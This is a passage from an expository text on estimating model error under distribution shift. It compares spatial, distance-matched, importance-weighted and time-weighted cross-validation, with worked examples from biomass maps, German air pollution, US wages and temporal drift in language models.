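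They advise making blocks at least as wide as the range of dependence in the model's errors, and probably wider, since fitting the model may have hidden some of the dependence. But blocks that are too wide can test the model on predictions that the real task may never require. If the analyst holds out the entire north of a continent, for example, the model must predict cold places after training only on warmer ones. Small blocks assigned to folds in a checkerboard pattern reduce this problem because every fold then contains a mix of conditions.

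Choosing the width by the range alone can also fail. Roberts and colleagues predicted where Douglas firs grow in western North America. The dependence in their model's errors vanished beyond about 220 km, but the AUC kept falling at much greater distances from the training data. They suggest that competitors, diseases and local adaptation differ between regions, so a relation learned in one region holds less well in another.

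In the simulation, Roberts and colleagues trained a model on one landscape and defined the true error as its error in predicting the other 99. That is the right standard for a model that will be used somewhere new. But most maps cover the region where the measurements were made, and the error in the unmeasured parts of that region can be much lower.

### The case against spatial folds

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, start from the error of the finished map. If the map has N cells, with true value $z(s_i)$ and predicted value $\hat z(s_i)$ in cell i, its root mean squared error is

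$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\hat z(s_i) - z(s_i)\big)^2}.$$

Every cell counts equally, including the cells next to a measurement. Spatial folds exclude exactly those easy cells, so they should overstate the error.

To test this, Wadoux and colleagues took a published biomass map of a 928 by 1,642 km area of the Amazon basin and treated it as the truth. They drew 500 samples of 500 cells under each of three designs: evenly spaced, completely random, and clustered. For each sample they trained a random forest on 28 inputs, estimated its error in several ways, and compared the estimates with the actual error over the whole area.

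Random 10-fold cross-validation was nearly unbiased for the evenly spaced and random samples but understated the error for the clustered ones. The spatial methods, which followed the procedure of Ploton and colleagues, overstated the error under all three designs, severely so with buffers. Even for clustered samples, random folds gave estimates closer to the true error than spatial folds did.

Distance helps explain why the buffers did so badly. When 500 cells are scattered at random over an area of this size, a typical place on the map is only about 28 km from the nearest measured cell. The buffers had a radius of 350 km, slightly more than the range of dependence in the biomass map. A buffer in the middle of the area removed about a quarter of it, and the model had to predict from data at least 12 times as far away as usual.

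One weakness of the test is that the "true" biomass came from a model. It was one of the two maps that Ploton and colleagues had questioned, and it was made using MODIS data, which were also among the 28 inputs to the random forests. The map may therefore have been easier to predict than real biomass. This could change the size of the errors, but it does not affect the argument about which cells spatial folds leave out.

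Wadoux and colleagues recommend probability sampling instead. After making the map, researchers choose new places to measure at random, giving every place a known, positive chance of selection. If all places have the same chance, the average squared error at the chosen places is an unbiased estimate of the average over the map. Spatial dependence does not invalidate this estimate, because the randomness comes from the choice of places, not from the forest. With 500 places and normally distributed errors, the estimated RMSE would typically be off by about 3%, however the errors are arranged in space.

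Someone has to travel to those places, though, and many may be remote or closed to visitors. When researchers have data only from convenient places, such as logging concessions, Wadoux and colleagues accept that ordinary cross-validation can still be useful. But nobody can then verify how accurate the estimate is.

### Between the measurements or beyond them

The two sides were estimating errors for different tasks, much like predicting test scores at known schools and at new ones. If measurements cover a region evenly, every place on the map has measured neighbours, and users want the model to use them. Spatial folds then overestimate the map's error. Random folds underestimate the error when the model predicts for a region without measurements.

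Many real maps combine both tasks. The African inventories lie in dense clusters with large gaps between them, so some of the map is close to data and some is far away. Suppose that 40% of a map is near the data, with the typical error of 56.5 tonnes that random folds gave, and that 60% is so far away that the model does no better than the average, with an error of 82. The RMSE of the whole map is then

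$$\sqrt{0.4 \times 56.5^2 + 0.6 \times 82^2} \approx 73.$$

Neither a purely random design nor a design with wide buffers would give this number. Ploton and colleagues did map the expected R-squared at each place, based on its distance from the nearest data. This is more useful than a single score to someone using the biomass map in a particular district.

### Matching the distances

If the error depends on the distance to the nearest measurement, an analyst can calculate these distances for the whole map and choose folds that reproduce them. Milà, Mateu and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to do this in *Nearest neighbour distance matching Leave‐One‐Out Cross‐Validation for map validation*. Their method holds out one point at a time. Where validation distances are too short compared with those on the map, it removes training points near the held-out point until the two distributions of distances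 match.

Suppose foresters have measured eight plots along a 100 km road, at kilometres 20, 21, 28, 29, 70, 71, 78 and 79. They want to map biomass along the whole road, which they represent by ten locations spaced 10 km apart, from kilometre 5 to kilometre 95. The distances from these locations to the nearest plot are 15, 5, 3, 6, 16, 15, 5, 3, 6 and 16 km, an average of 9 km.

Suppose also that the model's average error is 20 tonnes per hectare at a measured plot and rises by 1 tonne with each kilometre from the nearest plot, up to a maximum of 50 tonnes. The average error over the map is then 29. The foresters could estimate this average by holding out single plots, adjacent pairs (such as kilometres 20 and 21), or whole clusters of four.

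| Held out | Distance to nearest training plot | W | Estimated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single plots | 1 km | 8.0 km | 21 |
| Pairs | 7 or 8 km | 4.5 km | 27.5 |
| Clusters of four | 41 to 50 km | 36.5 km | 50 |

W, the Wasserstein statistic, measures how badly the distances match. Let $G_{map}(r)$ be the fraction of map locations within distance r of a measured plot, and $G_{CV}(r)$ the fraction of held-out plots within distance r of a training plot. Then

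$$W = \int \big|G_{CV}(r) - G_{map}(r)\big|\,dr.$$

Holding out pairs gives the smallest W and the best estimate. The estimate is still slightly optimistic, mainly because four of the ten map locations are 15 or 16 km from a plot. No split of these eight plots can produce such a distance, because any two of them are either at most 9 km or at least 41 km apart.

Holding out one point at a time is slow for large datasets. Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *kNNDM CV*, therefore developed a version with k folds:

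1. Calculate the distance from each map location to the nearest measured point, and from each measured point to the nearest other one.
2. Test whether the distances between measured points are significantly shorter than those on the map. If not, use random folds and stop.
3. Otherwise, group the measured points by location into q clusters, trying up to 100 values of q between k and the number of points.
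4. For each q, merge the clusters into k folds so that neighbouring clusters go into different folds.
5. Calculate W for each set of folds and keep the set with the smallest value.

Folds made from few clusters resemble large blocks, and they become closer to random as the number of clusters grows. The right point between these extremes depends on the map. For 4,000 strongly clustered points, this version took 1.2 minutes, including model training, while the original method took 4.8 days.

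### Tests under random and clustered sampling

Milà and colleagues compared three methods that hold out one point at a time. Holding out points without a buffer gave good estimates if the sample was random or if spatial dependence reached only a short distance. Adding a buffer gave estimates that were realistic for new areas but generally too pessimistic for places between the measurements. Distance matching was reliable in every scenario they tried.

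Linnenbrink and colleagues tested the k-fold version of distance matching on an artificial map of the Iberian Peninsula, using samples of 100 points in five patterns from evenly spaced to strongly clustered. Random folds estimated the error well for random samples but underestimated it for clustered ones. Spatial folds generally overestimated it. Distance matching gave reasonable estimates for all five patterns, although they varied more from sample to sample when the points were strongly clustered. The test conditions were favourable because the artificial outcome was built from the same kind of climate variables that the model used as inputs.

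They also checked whether W indicates how good an estimate will be. On the Iberian map, W explained at least 60% of the variation in how far the estimates were from the truth. In a second test, on a map of European biomass with 5,000 sample points, it explained only 28%. The k-fold version was again accurate for most patterns, but both it and spatial folds were too optimistic for the strongly clustered pattern. Spatial folds had been too pessimistic in the Amazon, but when the gaps between clusters are large enough, even holding out whole blocks leaves the validation distances too short.

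Using fewer folds makes each one larger, which allows longer distances between validation and training data but leaves less data for training. In the Iberian test, two folds gave the best match for clustered samples but made the estimates too pessimistic. Four or six folds gave better estimates.

*Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation* (de Bruin, Brus and colleagues, 2022) reports the European test. The four researchers behind the Amazon study wrote it with a fifth as a follow-up. One of the remedies they tried keeps the random folds and weights the errors by how densely each area was sampled. (Target-weighted cross-validation, which Brenning and Suesse proposed, weights the errors by distance and by other features of each prediction.) According to Linnenbrink and colleagues, the remedies de Bruin and colleagues tried could still considerably overstate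 or understate the error, depending on the sampling pattern.

Milà (2026), in *Nearest neighbor distance matching Cross-validation in CAST*, applied distance matching to real measurements from Spain. The country's 195 temperature stations are spread fairly evenly, but its 124 fine particle pollution stations are concentrated in a few areas. The table shows the results of holding out one station at a time.

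| Outcome | Method | R-squared | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Ordinary | 0.91 | 0.86 °C |
| Temperature | Distance matching | 0.91 | 0.88 °C |
| Fine particles | Ordinary | 0.35 | 2.89 µg/m³ |
| Fine particles | Distance matching | 0.19 | 3.25 µg/m³ |

For temperature, the method removed almost no stations. For fine particles, it removed an average of about four of the 123 other stations, and R-squared fell by almost half. The true error over the whole country is unknown, so we can't confirm from this comparison that the lower score is more accurate.

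The method also assumes that distance is what makes a place hard to predict. It ignores direction and whether a place has an unusual climate for its distance from the data. Analysts must know in advance which area the map will cover and choose new folds if that area changes.

### Places unlike any in the data

For global maps, it is often impossible to hold out data that are as far from the training data as the places being mapped. Meyer and Pebesma (2022), in *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables*, point out that such maps usually use whatever data exist, mostly from Europe and North America, and within those regions from a few intensively studied areas. In three datasets behind global maps of soil properties, leaf traits and nematodes, they found that the measured points were much closer to each other than the rest of the land surface was to them.

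They agree with Ploton and colleagues that random folds are too optimistic for such data, and with Wadoux and colleagues that a random sample of the mapped area would avoid the problem. But they doubt that anyone will ever collect a random sample of the world's soils. Validation points can be as far from the training data as the mapped locations are only if some of the samples are that far apart. If all the data come from one cluster, no choice of folds can show how well the model predicts far from it. A few clusters provide some long distances but very few independent comparisons.

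They advise leaving parts of the map blank. In earlier work, they proposed calculating a model's area of applicability, the places where the inputs are similar enough to the training data for the estimated error to apply. Mapmakers would grey out everywhere else. The software package CAST includes this calculation and distance matching.

Greying out matters most when other researchers reuse a map. Several global maps took their soil inputs from an earlier global soil map, which used modelled climate maps. Each group treated its inputs as true values, so errors in places without data could pass from one map to the next. Meyer and Pebesma also object to judging a global map by a single score, because averaging over continents and climate zones can hide how accurate the map is in any particular region.

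The area of applicability depends on the recorded inputs, and a model can fail even where these resemble the training data. In their buffer test, Ploton and colleagues tested the model only on squares whose climate, terrain and satellite values were within the range of the remaining training data. R-squared still fell to about zero when the buffer exceeded 100 km. A mapmaker who compared only the ranges of the inputs would not have greyed out any of those squares.

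## Air pollution across Germany: reweighting the validation errors

Distance matching imitates deployment by changing which points the analyst holds out. Another way is to keep the folds and multiply each validation error by an importance weight, so that the kinds of case common in deployment dominate the average. Brenning and Suesse used such weights to estimate the error of a map of Germany's nitrogen dioxide, an air pollutant that comes largely from traffic.

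The data were average pollutant concentrations in 2018 at 503 monitoring stations. The task was to predict the concentration in every cell of a 2 km grid from elevation, terrain, distance to the coast and population density. Half of the stations were in the most densely populated 2% of the country. Concentrations were also harder to predict in cities, where the errors of a simple linear model had three times the variance they had in rural areas.

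An invented example with similar proportions shows what this does to the estimate. Suppose there are 500 stations, half urban and half rural, and the average squared error is 90 at urban stations and 30 at rural ones. Ordinary cross-validation averages the two groups equally and gets 60, so the root mean squared error (RMSE) is 7.7. But only 2% of the map is urban, so the average over the map is

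0.02 × 90 + 0.98 × 30 = 31.2,

and the RMSE is 5.6. To get this figure from the same validation errors, the analyst multiplies each urban error by 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 and each rural error by 0.98/0.5 = 1.96, and then averages as usual.

### Importance-weighted cross-validation

Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, turned this into a general method. Let $p_{data}(x)$ be the density of inputs x in the existing data and $p_{deploy}(x)$ their density in deployment. The importance weight of a case is the ratio

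$$w(x) = \frac{p_{deploy}(x)}{p_{data}(x)}.$$

Write ℓ(x) for the model's average loss on cases with inputs x. A covariate shift leaves ℓ(x) unchanged. The average weighted loss over the data is then

$$\int \frac{p_{deploy}(x)}{p_{data}(x)}\,\ell(x)\,p_{data}(x)\,dx = \int \ell(x)\,p_{deploy}(x)\,dx = R_{deploy}.$$

The importance-weighted cross-validation score is therefore the usual score with one extra factor:

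$$\hat R_{IWCV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,L\big(y_i, \hat f^{(-i)}(x_i)\big).$$

Sugiyama and colleagues proved that holding out one observation at a time makes the expected score equal to the expected deployment risk of a model trained on n − 1 observations. The proof holds for any model, training method and loss, but assumes the analyst knows the ratio exactly.

Reweighting also works when only the frequencies of the outcomes change. The weight is then each outcome's frequency in the new data divided by its frequency in the validation data. In the earlier spam filter example, an error on spam would count five times and an error on honest mail 0.56 times, and the weighted accuracy would be 80%, which is what the filter achieves on the new mix.

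In practice the analyst has to estimate the ratio. This requires the inputs of deployment cases but not their outcomes, which suits mapping, because satellite images and census figures exist for every cell of the map. Sugiyama and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to each set of inputs and divided one density by the other. You, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, called this cumbersome and inaccurate when there are many inputs. They instead trained a classifier to distinguish existing cases from deployment cases and converted its probabilities into weights:

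$$w(x) = \frac{n_{data}}{n_{deploy}} \cdot \frac{P(\text{deployment} \mid x)}{P(\text{data} \mid x)}.$$

Suppose there are 500 stations and 5,000 map cells, and the classifier gives a remote station a 98% probability of being a map cell. The station's weight is (500/5,000) × 0.98/0.02 = 4.9. If the probability were 99%, the weight would be 9.9. A difference of one percentage point, which hardly matters for classification, roughly doubles the station's influence on the estimate.

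Sugiyama and colleagues first tested the method on an artificial problem. They fitted a straight line to 150 noisy points on a curve and used it to predict in a region where the data were sparse. To adapt the line to that region, they weighted the training points, raising each weight to a power between 0 (ordinary training) and 1 (full weighting), and chose the power by cross-validation. Over 1,000 repetitions, the average squared error in the new region was 0.077 with powers chosen by importance-weighted cross-validation and 0.356 with powers chosen by ordinary cross-validation. The best possible choices gave 0.069.

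The gains on real data were much smaller. Sugiyama and colleagues used 14 sets of brain recordings from five people, in which a classifier predicted which of two commands the person intended. Because brain signals drift between sessions, the researchers estimated the weights from unlabeled recordings made at the start of the later session. Importance-weighted cross-validation had a lower error than ordinary cross-validation in three sets, by 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points (one or two test trials), and the same error in the other eleven.

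Analysts still commonly use the method to choose the power, according to *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026). The best power depends on several things they usually don't know, including how noisy the outcomes are and how accurately they estimated the ratio.

### Cases that validation never contains

The derivation divides by $p_{data}(x)$, so it fails if deployment includes inputs that the data never contain. Every kind of deployment case must therefore occur in validation, which is the coverage condition. Sugiyama and colleagues described their setting as "weak" extrapolation, in which the new region has some training points, but few.

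An analyst cannot tell from the weighted score that the condition has failed. If 20% of deployment cases are of a kind that never occurs in validation, their errors are missing from the weighted sum and the estimate is too low. Many analysts divide by the sum of the weights instead of by n, which in effect assumes that the model does as well on the missing cases as on the others.

A related method does give a warning. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared 12 ways to produce prediction intervals that should contain the true value 95% of the time. One weights past errors by the same density ratio and gives no finite interval when the weighted errors cannot support one. In five datasets, the deployment cases lay entirely outside the training range, such as concrete older than any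 tested specimen or air temperatures higher than any on record for a power plant. The method gave no finite interval for 98% of these cases. The rate was the same with the exact weights, so the cause was a shortage of relevant past errors rather than poor estimates of the ratio. For concrete, the few finite intervals it did give contained the true value only 67% of the time.

In the European biomass test, de Bruin and colleagues found the same limit for a map when they weighted the errors from random folds by sampling density. An error from an area with ten times as many points per square kilometre counted a tenth as much. They drew 100 samples under each of five designs. For clustered samples without large gaps, weighting gave less biased estimates than unweighted random folds or holding out whole blocks did, although substantial bias remained when the clustering was strong. When the samples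 left large parts of the map empty, the weighted estimates were far too optimistic because there were no errors from those parts to weight more heavily.

The coverage condition also applies to a case's position relative to the training data, which the recorded inputs don't capture. This is why weights could not correct the random folds in the four-school example. The analyst has to create the missing kind of case by holding out data differently before weights can adjust how common it is.

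Kaichao You and colleagues tried to satisfy the coverage condition by changing the inputs. Two collections of images may hardly overlap pixel by pixel, but a neural network trained to ignore the differences between them turns both into similar features. They calculated the density ratio on those features, which makes extreme weights less likely. This works only if images with the same features are equally hard to classify in both collections. A covariate shift in the images doesn't guarantee that, because the network may have discarded the details that make one collection harder.

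### The price of unequal weights

When a few cases get large weights, the estimate depends mostly on them. The effective sample size measures this. It is the number of equally weighted observations that would give an estimate as stable as the weighted one, and analysts usually approximate it by

$$n_{eff} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

In the invented example, each of the 250 urban stations has a weight of 0.04 and each of the 250 rural ones has a weight of 1.96. The weights add up to 500, and their squares to 250 × 0.0016 + 250 × 3.8416 = 960.8. The effective sample size is therefore 500²/960.8, or about 260. The urban stations contribute almost nothing, because they represent only 2% of the map.

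The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) explains that the formula gives n when all weights are equal, and that its value falls toward 1 when a single weight dominates. In the book's extreme example, only about three of ten million draws from a standard normal distribution are expected to exceed 5. In the line-fitting problem of Sugiyama and colleagues, the formula gives about 10 for the 150 points. Importance-weighted cross-validation still chose well there, probably because the ordinary score was so biased.

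Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, warn against trusting the formula too much, because it uses the weights but not the errors being averaged. If the prediction errors in the example follow normal distributions, the standard error of the mean squared error is 4.2 without weights and 2.6 with them. The weighted estimate is more stable, even though its effective sample size is about half as large, because the weights nearly remove the urban stations, whose squared errors vary most. If the rural errors had varied more than the urban ones, weighting would have reduced precision by more than the formula indicates.

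The formula also doesn't show when the coverage condition fails. If all 500 stations were urban, they might all get the same weight, and the effective sample size would be 500 even though the data contained nothing about 98% of the map. Elvira and colleagues point out that the effective sample size is never below 1, even for a sample that is useless for the purpose.

### Target-weighted cross-validation

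Brenning and Suesse combined weights with folds that create the missing kinds of case. They describe each prediction by a few task descriptors: some of the inputs, and the distance from the place to the nearest training point. Their method, target-weighted cross-validation, works as follows:

1. Calculate the descriptors for every cell of the map.
2. Hold out one measured point, remove the training points within some distance of it, train the model on the rest and predict the held-out point. Record the error and the descriptors.
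3. Repeat this with different points and different buffer distances, until the validation cases cover the range of descriptors found on the map.
4. Divide each descriptor into categories, such as five bands of population density and five of distance.
5. Set the weights so that each category has the same share of the total weight as it has of the map.
6. Calculate the weighted average of the errors.

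The fifth step replaces the density ratio. Suppose that in the invented example 30% of the validation cases are far from the nearest training station, compared with 60% of the map, and that this proportion is the same for urban and rural stations. Far cases then need a factor of 0.6/0.3 = 2 and near cases a factor of 0.4/0.7 = 0.57. Multiplying these by the factors for population density gives a far rural case a weight of 1.96 × 2 = 3.92 and a near urban case a weight of 0.04 × 0.57 = 0.02. In real data the descriptors are related, so correcting the distance totals changes the population density totals. The analyst therefore corrects each in turn until all the totals match, a procedure survey statisticians call raking. Matching distance as well as population density lowers the effective sample size in the example from 260 to about 180, if each station supplies one case.

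This procedure avoids modeling the difference between stations and map cells, but it matches each descriptor separately, not in combination. That is enough only if the expected loss is a sum of parts that each depend on one descriptor. For example, a model might be accurate on high ground near a station and on low ground far from one, but fail on high ground far from any station. The totals for elevation and distance could then both match even though validation included too little high ground far from stations.

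Brenning and Suesse tested the method on artificial landscapes, where they knew the true error of each map. They drew samples of 200 points under random, clustered and preferential designs, and repeated the experiment 100 times. In the preferential design, some environmental conditions were more likely to be measured than others. They made the maps with random forests and with a form of kriging, which uses the variogram to interpolate between measurements.

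Random folds were much too optimistic for the clustered and preferential samples. Whole blocks were generally too pessimistic, especially for the random and preferential samples. Distance matching removed the bias for clustered samples but not for preferential ones. Only target-weighted cross-validation and importance-weighted cross-validation with the same buffers were nearly unbiased under all three designs and for both kinds of map. A second simulation, with an artificial species whose distribution depended on real climate variables, gave similar results.

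The failure of distance matching shows that more than distance can differ. The next table gives the effective sample size, as a share of the validation cases, as the weights match more descriptors.

| What the weights matched | Clustered sample | Preferential sample |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 80% | 99% |
| Distance and one environmental variable | 58% | 40% |
| Distance and four variables, in finer categories | 13% | 19% |

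For the preferential sample, matching the distances left the weights almost equal because the validation distances were already about right. The mismatch was in the environment, which distance weights cannot correct.

Adding variables and finer categories did not change the average error of the estimate, but it reduced the effective sample size to less than a fifth. The simulation suggests that matching a few well-chosen descriptors works as well as matching all of them. Those descriptors were easier to choose in the simulation, because Brenning and Suesse had designed the landscapes, than they would be in practice, where an analyst may not know which ones matter. For the versions with many descriptors, Brenning and Suesse also moved the weights partway toward equality, which makes the estimate more stable but brings back some bias. In the invented example, moving each weight a fifth of the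 way toward 1 would raise the effective sample size from 260 to about 315 and the estimated RMSE from 5.6 to 6.1.

### The estimate for Germany

For the nitrogen dioxide map, Brenning and Suesse generated 10,000 validation cases from the 503 stations. The weighted RMSE estimates were typically 15–35% lower than those from the other methods, which included random folds, whole blocks and distance matching. In the invented example, which uses the same threefold difference in squared error between urban and rural places, the drop is 28%.

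The usual methods therefore looked pessimistic, whereas random folds had been too optimistic for the biomass maps of central Africa. The German stations are closer to each other than most of the country is to any station, which makes validation too easy, but they are also mostly in cities, which makes it too hard. The second bias was probably larger because a nearby station helps little in predicting this pollutant. About 70% of the variation was so local that it appeared even between places close together.

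The choice of folds mattered less than the weights. Weighting the errors from random folds also gave low estimates. *Aligning Model Validation with Deployment*, a summary on Brenning's website, describes weighted random folds as adequate in this case but biased in other scenarios that the simulations covered.

Nobody knows the map's true error over the whole country, so the lower estimates may not be more accurate. The importance-weighted and target-weighted estimates agreed, but this is weak confirmation because both relied on the same few stations in thinly populated places. The effective sample size was only 63. Even if the errors were independent and normally distributed, an RMSE estimated from 63 observations would typically be off by about 9%, compared with 3% for 503. Measurements at randomly chosen places, which Wadoux and colleagues recommend for maps generally, would show which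 estimates are more accurate.

The weights also assume that a station is typical of the places that share its recorded inputs. If an agency puts its rural stations beside main roads, they may record higher concentrations than the fields around them, and the map's error in those fields could be quite different from its error at the stations. Population density and distance to the nearest station would not reveal this, so giving the rural stations more weight would also give more weight to errors that may not represent the fields.

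Even with perfect weights, the estimate depends on what the analyst counts as deployment. Brenning and Suesse averaged the error over the area of Germany, so a square kilometre of forest counted as much as a square kilometre of Berlin. Environmental agencies also use these maps to inform the public, and for that it may make more sense to count each resident equally. If half the population in the invented example lived in the urban 2% of the map, the squared error averaged over residents would be 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 30 = 60. The RMSE would then be 7.7, the same as from ordinary unweighted cross-validation.

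## Wages, flight delays and language-model benchmarks: how much recent data should count

The weights for Germany's pollution map relied on a known target, since Brenning and Suesse could look up the population density of every cell on the map. An analyst who will use a model next year can't do this, because next year's cases don't exist yet. The analyst does have data from past periods, and usually expects recent ones to resemble next year more than distant ones do, but it is less clear how much more the recent periods should count.

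### Sliding-window cross-validation

A time split like the ones chemists use tests a model at a single date. Sliding-window cross-validation repeats the test along the whole record. The analyst trains on a fixed number of consecutive periods, validates on the periods that come next, then moves both sets one period forward and repeats. Each position of the window is one fold.

In *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift*, Baranovski gives an example with ten periods, in which each fold trains on three periods and validates on two. For T periods, a training width of h and a validation width of m, the number of folds is

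$$K = T - h - m + 1 = 10 - 3 - 2 + 1 = 6.$$

| Fold | Trains on periods | Validates on periods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–3 | 4–5 |
| 2 | 2–4 | 5–6 |
| 3 | 3–5 | 6–7 |
| 4 | 4–6 | 7–8 |
| 5 | 5–7 | 8–9 |
| 6 | 6–8 | 9–10 |
| Final model | 8–10 | |

The analyst fits every candidate model in every fold, averages each candidate's six scores and keeps the candidate with the lowest average. The analyst then retrains that model on periods 8 to 10 and uses it from period 11.

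Every fold imitates that last step by training on as many periods as the final model does, and never on anything later than its validation periods. The analyst can also set the validation width to match how long the model will be used. With a width of two, half of the validation errors come from one period after training and half from two periods after.

The plain average gives period 10, the newest, half as much weight as each of periods 5 to 9, because those periods appear in two validation sets and period 10 in only one. On average, the validation errors come from period 7, four periods before the model goes into use.

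Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, compared ways of estimating a forecaster's error on 62 real series and three artificial ones. Their results suggest that ordinary cross-validation, which ignores time order, is acceptable for stationary series, whose statistical behavior stays the same over time. On the real series, the most accurate estimates came from methods that always tested on data later than the training data.

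### Predicting forward and backward in time

Folds that ignore time order let a model train on later periods and validate on earlier ones. For text, predicting the past from the future seems to be easier than the reverse, so these folds can underestimate a model's error on future data.

Thomas and colleagues trained a separate small language model (a model that learns to predict the next word of a text) on web text from each year between 2013 and 2025, using three large collections, not all of which covered every year. They tested each model on text from the other years. Because some years' text is harder to predict, they subtracted the loss of the model trained on the test year. The remaining loss grew with the gap between the training and test years, and it was larger when the training year came first. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, had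 found the same asymmetry with larger models and tasks based on news, tweets and scientific papers.

Court decisions from Ukraine are a more extreme example. Ovcharov (2026), in *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction*, trained language models to predict from the facts of a civil or commercial case whether the court would grant the claim, dismiss it or grant it in part. The table shows one model's macro-F1, a score out of 100 that weights the three outcomes equally.

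| Trained on decisions from | Tested on 2008–2013 | Tested on 2022–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2013 | 67.2 | 46.9 |
| 2022–2026 | 69.3 | 60.3 |

The model trained on the early decisions scored 20 points lower on the late decisions than on the early ones. Across the four models that Ovcharov tried, this drop ranged from 11 to 27 points. Part of the drop occurs because the late decisions, from the period of martial law, are harder for any model. Comparing the two rows removes that part. On the late decisions, the model trained on early decisions scored 13.4 points lower than the one trained on late decisions. On the early decisions, the model trained on late decisions did no worse than the one trained on early decisions. Ovcharov's explanation is that new laws mostly add to old ones, so recent decisions still contain the older law, but old decisions can't contain the newer law.

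An analyst who held out each of the two periods in turn would report an average score of about 58, although the score is 46.9 for predicting the later period and 69.3 for predicting the earlier one. Random folds would give an even more optimistic estimate, because the training data would include cases from both periods.

Time order matters less when the validation data only serve to choose settings. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (Cai and Ye, 2025) used *TabReD* (2024), a benchmark of dated tables on subjects such as house prices and delivery times that tests every model on data from after the training period. Researchers usually took the validation data from the latest part of the remaining record. When Cai and Ye drew them at random instead, the performance of 11 methods on the test data improved by 2.17% on average.

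Cai and Ye traced most of the gain to the training data. As in the toxicity benchmark, the models never trained on their validation cases, which under a time split are the newest and most like the test data. They then trained on the newest data and validated on the oldest, which improved performance by 2.18% and gave much more stable results than random validation sets. In sliding-window cross-validation, the analyst instead limits the problem by retraining the chosen model on the newest window.

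### A bound on the cost of choosing wrongly

Once the folds follow the order of time, the analyst still has to decide how to weight them. Baranovski derived a limit on how much a given set of fold weights can cost. The derivation assumes that the population changes gradually, and measures the change by total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, so it ranges from 0 to 1. For any two periods t and t′, the assumption is

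$$d_{TV}(P_t, P_{t'}) \le L\,|t-t'|^{\alpha}.$$

L sets the speed of the drift, and α, which is above 0 and at most 1, sets how the limit grows with the gap. If L is 0.05 and α is 1, neighboring periods differ by at most 0.05 and periods ten apart by at most 0.5. Beyond 20 periods, the two populations can have nothing in common under this assumption. If α is close to 0, the limit on the difference from this month is almost as large for last month as for a month ten years ago.

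This distance is convenient because it limits how much a model's error can change. If every loss lies between 0 and M, a model's average losses in two periods differ by at most M times the distance between the periods. For an error rate, M is 1, so if the distance is 0.05, the error rate can change by at most 5 percentage points.

The excess risk is the deployment risk of the chosen candidate minus that of the best candidate. Let $w_k$ be the weight of fold k, with weights that add up to 1 and that the analyst fixes before seeing the data. In a slightly simplified form, the bound states that with high probability

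$$\text{excess risk} \le M\sum_k w_k d_k + \sum_k w_k e_k + M c\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k w_k^2}.$$

The terms have the following meanings:

- The drift term $d_k$ adds up how far fold k's training and validation periods may lie from each other, from the final training window and from deployment.
- The estimation term $e_k$ reflects that each fold fits its models to limited data. It shrinks as the training window contains more observations.
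- The noise term comes from the limited number of validation cases. The factor c shrinks as each validation set grows and rises slowly with the number of candidates.

Equal weights do badly on long records because most folds are old. Suppose L is 0.05, α is 1, the record has 100 periods, and each fold trains on five periods and validates on one. Of the 95 folds, 71 validate at least 20 periods before the final training window begins, so the assumption gives no guarantee that they resemble that window at all. With 1,000 periods, this is true of 971 of 995 folds. In both cases only 24 folds are recent enough to be informative, and equal weights give most of the total weight to the others.

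Putting all the weight on the newest fold makes the drift term small but the noise term large. The square root in the formula is $1/\sqrt{K}$ for K equally weighted folds and 1 for a single fold, so with 95 folds, using only the newest makes the noise term almost ten times as large as equal weighting does.

### Half-life weights for six folds

Baranovski also tested a compromise in which a fold's weight halves for every h periods further back it lies, where h is the training width. Each fold gets ρ times the weight of the next newer one, with $\rho = 2^{-1/h}$. In the example with ten periods, h is 3 and ρ is 0.794. From newest to oldest, the raw weights are 1, 0.794, 0.630, 0.5, 0.397 and 0.315. Dividing them by their sum, 3.64, gives the weights in the table.

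| Fold | Equal weights | Half-life weights | Newest fold only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (oldest) | 0.167 | 0.087 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.167 | 0.109 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.167 | 0.138 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.167 | 0.173 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.167 | 0.218 | 0 |
| 6 (newest) | 0.167 | 0.275 | 1 |
| Noise factor $\sqrt{\sum w_k^2}$ | 0.41 | 0.44 | 1 |

The newest fold counts about three times as much as the oldest, but the noise factor is only 7% higher than under equal weights, so the half-life rule is a mild correction here. The correction is stronger on a long record. With a training width of five, the weighted average is as noisy as an equally weighted average of about 14 folds, no matter how many older folds the record contains.

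Baranovski simulated data in which the best of four simple models changed slowly over time, with ten observations per period. As the record grew, equal weights came to favor the model that had been best in the distant past but was now the worst of the four. Weights that decayed with age avoided this. With 160 periods, values of ρ between 0.7 and 0.8 gave the lowest excess risk, about a third of that from using the newest fold alone.

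### Fifty years of American wages

The first real test was to predict the logarithm of a full-time worker's hourly wage, using the Current Population Survey, a US government household survey, for the earnings years 1975 to 2025. Baranovski compared five regressions, each with one predictor: education, sex, age, race and Hispanic origin, or marital status.

The test treated all the workers in each year's data, about 8,000 to 15,000 people, as that year's whole population, which made it possible to calculate each regression's true deployment risk. Cross-validation used only a random sample from each year. Each fold trained on five years and validated on the next one.

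Sex was the best single predictor of pay up to 1982, and education was the best from 1983 on. With samples of 2,000 workers a year, every weighting was likely to choose the wrong predictor for 1983, because no fold had yet validated on a year in which education was best. Selection by the newest fold switched to education first. The half-life weights took until 1988 to switch, and the equal weights took until 1990.

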